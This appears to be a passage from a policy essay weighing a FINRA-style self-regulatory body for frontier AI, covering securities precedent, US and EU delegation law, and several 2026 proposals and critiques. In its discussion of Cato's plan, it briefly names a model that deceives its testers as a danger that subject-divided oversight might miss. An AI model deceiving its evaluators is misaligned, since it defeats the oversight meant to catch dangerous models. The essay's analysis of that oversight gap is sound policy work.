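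Complaints of leniency have continued. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the brokerage firms that fund it. Its former head of enforcement, Brad Bennett, has said that some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", it labelled none, although SLCG Economic Consulting thought at least 13 qualified. SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, so it has some interest in finding misconduct, but it worked from public records that others can check.

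Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied individual financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and these advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Roughly half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44% of those who lost their jobs found another in the industry within a year. Some of the records are only settled complaints, which may not have justified a ban. The study was possible because FINRA has a public database where investors can see an adviser's history.

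A government agency might have done no better. Bernard Madoff ran a huge fraud from a firm that belonged to the brokers' association for decades, and the SEC also missed it, despite detailed warnings from an outside analyst. FINRA's history suggests that an industry body can handle much routine inspection but tends to be lenient with its largest members unless someone outside is watching.

### When may a private body use public power?

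American courts have limited industry bodies of this kind since the 1930s. A 1935 law let the companies that mined more than two-thirds of the country's coal, together with representatives of more than half its coal miners, set maximum working hours for the rest of the industry. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because the law gave some coal companies power over others whose interests might conflict with theirs. A statute that let four of six AI developers decide what the other two may release would have the same defect.

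Congress tried again with a law that let coal producers propose minimum prices, which a public commission could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld that law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940). The two cases established the private nondelegation doctrine. Under this doctrine, a private body may use government power only if an accountable agency keeps the final authority to approve, disapprove or modify what it does, according to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024).

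For years the doctrine caused no problems in the securities business. Then FINRA tried to expel Alpine Securities, a Utah broker, in an expedited case. The expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC reviewed it, and Alpine would probably have gone out of business before it could win an appeal. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington held that such an expulsion was probably unconstitutional. FINRA could go ahead with its hearing but could not expel Alpine until the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

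The Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2025. Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire* reports that the case has returned to the trial court, where Alpine's other constitutional claims are pending. The firm describes *Smith v. SEC*, a March 2026 ruling by another appeals court, as a procedural victory for FINRA that contained a warning about its structure.

The horse racing cases are further along, and judges disagree. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, rejected the original law because the FTC had to adopt any Authority rule consistent with the statute, even one it thought unwise. Congress promptly gave the FTC the power to change the rules. The Fifth Circuit then accepted the law's rulemaking provisions but not its enforcement provisions. *For Second Time in Two Years, Fifth Circuit Rules HISA Enforcement Provisions* (Thornton, 2026) reports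 that on June 11, 2026 the court again held that the Authority has too much freedom to investigate and punish before any government official is involved.

The Sixth Circuit had reached the opposite result in December 2025, because it considered the FTC's oversight sufficient. Oklahoma has asked the Supreme Court to decide. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (2026), filed in August, presents the FTC as in charge, describing the Authority as a private entity that proposes rules and helps the FTC enforce the law.

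A private AI body could probably write tests and inspect companies under either view, but blocking a release would carry more legal risk. If the body's refusal took effect immediately and the agency took six months to review it, the developer could lose its market in the meantime, much as Alpine could have lost its business. Congress could require the agency to decide within days, but the agency would then need enough experts of its own to evaluate the refusal rather than just approve it.

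### The European limit

European law on industry bodies supervised by government began with a 1958 ruling by the European Court of Justice. In the 1950s the High Authority, the executive of the European Coal and Steel Community, let two private bodies set up by steel companies run a fund that charged steelmakers a levy to subsidise expensive imported scrap. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged its bill, and the court ruled in its favour.

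Under the *Meroni* ruling, an institution can delegate only powers it has itself, and the delegate must obey the same duties as the institution, such as giving reasons. The delegated powers must be executive, clearly defined, and reviewable against objective criteria. The institution may not delegate discretion so wide that it amounts to making policy, because that would shift responsibility to people the treaty never entrusted with it. Majone has long complained that this doctrine stopped the EU from creating independent regulators with real authority.

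The court relaxed it somewhat in 2014, when the judges rejected Britain's challenge to a law that let the European Securities and Markets Authority ban short selling (betting that a price will fall) in an emergency. The regulator could act only if there was a threat to markets or financial stability across borders and national authorities had not dealt with it adequately. It had to consult others first, and its bans were temporary. The judges also stressed that the regulator, unlike the scrap funds, was a public body created by the EU's legislature.

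This leaves little room for a European equivalent of FINRA that decides on AI releases. A private body could run a specified test and report whether a model passed. If it also decided how much danger is acceptable, it would be exercising the kind of discretion that *Meroni* forbids. Even a public agency would need fairly precise criteria for that decision.

### Proposals for an industry body for AI

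The idea gained support quickly in the summer of 2026, after the government improvised restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. On July 14 Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposed a Standards Body that industry would mostly fund and the federal government would oversee. It would pick the benchmarks that decide which models count as frontier, and test those models alongside federal agencies and national laboratories. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* reports that he wants independent members to hold most of the board's seats.

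Developers would at first share a model voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model from any country would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accepted the practical reasons for starting voluntarily but told Fortune's Kahn that there must be a clear path to a compulsory system. Hassabis gives no date or measure for when the tests are good enough, so the voluntary stage could last as long as the companies wanted.

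Hassabis also suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers "if deemed necessary". The essay doesn't specify who would decide this. That is a political decision, and a board of computer scientists has no special claim to make it.

Google's plan is more cautious than the one from Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026) calls for a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO, under the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department. Until agreed technical standards exist, auditors would check once a year whether each company had followed its own published safety framework. Before releasing a substantially new model, a company would attest that it had followed its framework. The audit reports would be confidential, and companies could respond to the findings before the auditors finalised them.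 A developer with a weak framework could pass such an audit by following it, whereas Hassabis would have outsiders test the model itself.

The Trump administration was also working on a plan for such a body. *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, said that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. The plan was meant to satisfy both Wall Street firms worried about cyberattacks and AI companies tired of unpredictable orders. The report did not specify what tests the regulator would run, who would fund it, or what the SEC would do about AI companies. The SEC has experience supervising self-regulatory organizations but no particular expertise in biological weapons.

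Thomas, a lawyer who had suggested an AI version of FINRA in April, supplied most of the missing detail in July. Under his plan, Congress would require every company with a model trained on at least 10^26 computing operations to join the industry body. A new supervisor, built from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would approve the body's rules and could update the threshold. The body's staff would examine models before release, as well as models a company uses only internally. A developer could appeal a decision to the board, the supervisor and then a federal court.

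Thomas also tries to correct the weakness of NERC's supervisor by letting the agency order the body to propose a rule by a deadline, and write the rule itself if the response is inadequate. A levy on companies that provide computing power would fund the body, making it harder for developers to threaten its budget. If those companies sold $300 billion of computing a year, a levy of 0.1% would raise $300 million, enough to pay about 300 engineers at the $1 million a year he thinks each one costs.

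### Licensed competitors and public agencies

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes several private regulators instead of one. A government commission would license them, and developers could choose whether to join one and which. A certified developer would be protected from most lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misused its model, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Its private regulator would audit it every year and could withdraw this protection.

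Competition between regulators might produce better tests, but it also lets developers leave for a more lenient regulator, as the credit rating agencies' customers could. To deter leniency, Ball proposes that the government be able to revoke the licence of a regulator that ignores serious failings. All the developers it certified would then lose their protection at once. Ball admits that this penalty is blunt. A commission might hesitate to use it, since a careful developer would suffer for another's mistake.

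Ball's incentive also weakens the developer's financial reason to be careful. In the earlier example, a 1% chance of a disaster gave the developer an expected bill of $0.5 billion, half its profit from the release. With full protection, that bill disappears if a customer causes the disaster, and only the regulator's standards restrain the developer. Ball suggests that lawmakers could limit the protection to smaller harms, such as property damage below $500 million. Developers would then still have a financial reason to guard against the larger harms that people worry about most.

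OpenAI and Anthropic preferred public bodies. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would have CAISI evaluate the most capable models before their public release, but CAISI could not block a release. Later versions of a model would need a new evaluation only if they crossed set thresholds. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, as drug companies could before 1962. The plan leaves the final decision on each model with the developer, although OpenAI writes that democratic governments should determine the rules. The developer would, however, have to publish the findings and its response, which would make ignoring the findings embarrassing.

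Dario Amodei wants an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. It could block a model from its first day, according to Axios. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would let private verifiers help with inspections once there are enough good verifiers. Only the government could set standards or penalise a company. Officials could halt a dangerous release at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it.

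| Proposal | Who examines a model | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | An industry-funded body with federal agencies | Nobody at first, later the body |
| Google | Independent auditors | Unclear until technical standards exist |
| Treasury-backed plan | A body under the SEC | Not settled |
| Thomas | The SRO's staff | The SRO, subject to its supervisor and the courts |
| Ball | Competing private regulators | Nobody, but a company without a certificate can be sued |
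| OpenAI | CAISI | The developer |
| Amodei | A federal agency | The agency |
| ARI | Government examiners, perhaps with private help later | The government, subject to the courts |

### Where the plans stood in December 2026

Hassabis had hoped to see the new body working before the end of the year, but by early December nobody had set one up. Officials had circulated a draft executive order that called for an SRO for the leading developers, but it had stalled, as The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported. The White House was relying instead on the voluntary accord of September, which no agency with statutory power supervises. Google's FARO and the designs by Thomas and Ball remained proposals.

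Congress was considering proposals closer to Amodei's agency. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major ones, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies. OpenAI's proposal for mandatory evaluation without a veto had not become law either.

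### Is a private board safer from politics?

Thomas thinks the Supreme Court has strengthened the case for a self-regulatory organization (SRO). Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the heads of most agencies, so a new AI agency could lose its experts if they displeased him. The president could not dismiss the directors of a private non-profit. Under Thomas's plan, they would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them.

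Recent events at CAISI support this. The administration replaced its first choice to lead the centre because he had once worked for Anthropic, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, as Kahn reports. An engineer considering a job there could reasonably wonder how long any director's plans would last. Thomas also argues that Congress will never let an agency pay its staff $1 million a year. That is probably right, but Congress lets the Federal Reserve fund itself and set its own salaries, so an agency can be exempt from the usual pay and funding rules.

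But the agency above the private body would still answer to the president. In Thomas's design, the agency approves the body's rules and budget, can veto new directors, hears appeals, and may write a rule if the body fails to. A president who wanted lenient treatment for one company could press the agency to grant that company's appeal. Thomas would require the agency to give reasons, consult the public and defend its rules in court, which would slow open interference. The body would protect the experts' jobs and test results better than it would protect the final decision.

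The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, one of the bodies Google uses as a model, shows that members of a private supervisor can lose their protection from dismissal. Congress created the board in 2002 as a private non-profit to supervise auditors. The SEC appoints its members, and Congress had limited the grounds for removing them, but the Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2010 because the members used executive power. The SEC dismissed the chair in 2021, and another chair resigned in 2025 at the request of the SEC's new head. FINRA's governors are better protected because FINRA's members and board choose them, and the SEC can remove a governor only for serious misconduct.

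That safety depends on courts continuing to treat FINRA as private. In its *Brief in Opposition* (2025) in the Alpine case, FINRA called itself a private corporation with a "centuries-old tradition" of securities self-regulation. An AI body would have no such tradition. If Congress wrote its charter, named its first directors and let it ban products, a judge might well decide that it was part of the government and that the president could dismiss its leaders. If the judge decided it was private, it would need closer supervision by people the president can dismiss. Thomas's insulation therefore works best for a body with modest powers.

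It also does little to answer the democratic objection, and in one respect strengthens it. Chief Justice Roberts complained in *Slaughter* that voters could not hold an independent commissioner accountable through the president. It would be even harder for them to hold accountable a director whom the industry had helped to choose. Under Thomas's plan, a new independent director would need the votes of a majority of the industry directors and a majority of the sitting independent ones. On a board like FINRA's, which has ten industry directors, five of them could block every candidate they found too strict.

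Thomas argues for the double majority on the grounds that the companies would respect directors they had helped to choose. Their respect would help with cooperation, but a regulator also needs the respect of the people affected by its mistakes. Majone wanted elected politicians to appoint an agency's leaders, define its task by law and overrule it in public. Thomas's plan meets the last two conditions but falls short on appointments. Congress could fix this by letting the Senate or a mixed public committee choose the independent directors, though that would bring some politics back into the choice.

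This matters more if the board also decides how much risk is acceptable than if it only designs tests. A board that voters cannot hold accountable should not make that decision merely because a president might make it badly.

### Objections from Cato and the Council on Foreign Relations

A commentary published by the Cato Institute in August attacks this arrangement from the opposite side. In 1934 Congress left the stock exchanges to govern themselves, and a later SEC chairman, William O. Douglas, said that the government would keep a shotgun behind the door, ready but preferably unused. By 1975 the gaps in this approach were clear, and Congress gave the SEC power over many more of the exchanges' rules and decisions. Cato expects the same for AI. It argues that a private body that can keep an AI model off the market must have close public supervision, which will bring back the delays that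 self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

The history is accurate, but someone who cares about democratic control can read it as a success, because the exchanges had too much freedom and an elected legislature reduced it. Supervision also delays decisions less if the agency approves general rules in advance and reviews only the refusals that a developer contests.

Cato would divide the work among several small private bodies, each supervised by an agency with expertise in its subject. A cybersecurity body might answer to the government's cybersecurity agency, and a biology body might answer to the health department. CAISI would set common minimum standards, and only public officials could impose a penalty or suspend a release. Separating tests from penalties is a good idea and would make the constitutional problems easier to solve. Dividing the tests by subject is less convincing, since one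 model can help with both a cyberattack and a pathogen. Its developer might need several approvals, and a danger outside every agency's field, such as a model that deceives its testers, could be missed. Cato assigns such cross-cutting questions to CAISI, which would give CAISI more power than the plan suggests.

Nguyen and colleagues, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, think a FINRA-style body could work but worry about its first design. FINRA has never produced a finding that was itself a national security secret. A body with early access to every leading model would soon produce one, and it would be a prime target for foreign spies. They propose that a small group with security clearances pass on what the intelligence agencies know, without writing the tests. They also propose that the body sort its results into public ratings, findings for the developer and classified details.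 The public would see only the ratings, so someone outside the body would need access to the rest to check the ratings.

They also doubt that the public would trust a body that measured only what companies and security agencies fear, and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. They would reserve seats for public interest groups and allied governments. A bank in Frankfurt would then have at least an indirect voice, which neither Anthropic nor the US government gave it over Mythos. Thomas would deny foreign developers a vote, partly because they could not see classified tests. The two positions are compatible if allied officials can vote on standards without seeing every test result. However, considering jobs, privacy and inequality would give the body more reasons to make political choices.

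Their remaining objection is that benchmarks become less informative over time and a model may change after it has passed. Nguyen and colleagues would certify a developer's procedures and continuous monitoring, and have the body admit that its early verdicts are provisional. This is more honest than issuing a permanent certificate. But the body still has to decide whether to approve a particular model at a particular time, and good procedures alone don't show that the model is safe.

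Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, concludes from the history of finance that self-regulatory organizations (SROs) can be part of AI regulation but never all of it. FINRA is likewise only one part of securities regulation, since the SEC also writes rules and prosecutes fraud, and customers can bring their own claims.

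### Mandate, ownership and commercial interest

Government supervision can give a private body the **mandate** it lacks if Congress passes a statute. A statute could bind developers that never agreed to join, let a company appeal when the body refuses a release, and let elected representatives change the arrangement. An executive order could do much less. It could require testing for companies that sell to the government, and the Defense Production Act could protect a voluntary body from antitrust suits, but a company that wanted neither benefit could stay out.

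The gap in **ownership** narrows. FINRA has no stockholders, and its staff work for it rather than for a brokerage firm. An AI body set up this way would separate the people who judge a model from the people who own it. The industry would still help govern the body, but an outside agency could correct its decisions, which nobody could do with a consortium.

Most of the problem of **commercial interest** remains. If FINRA's 10 industry governors vote together, they need only two of the 12 public governors for a majority, while the public governors need all 12 of their votes to win without industry support. An AI board with the same makeup would give the companies similar influence over the rules, and its examiners might hope to work for them later. An appeal to the supervisor would help a developer whose rivals had blocked a safe model, but if the companies agreed on a lenient test, none of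 them would appeal. To catch this, someone outside the industry would need the right to see the evidence and demand a review.
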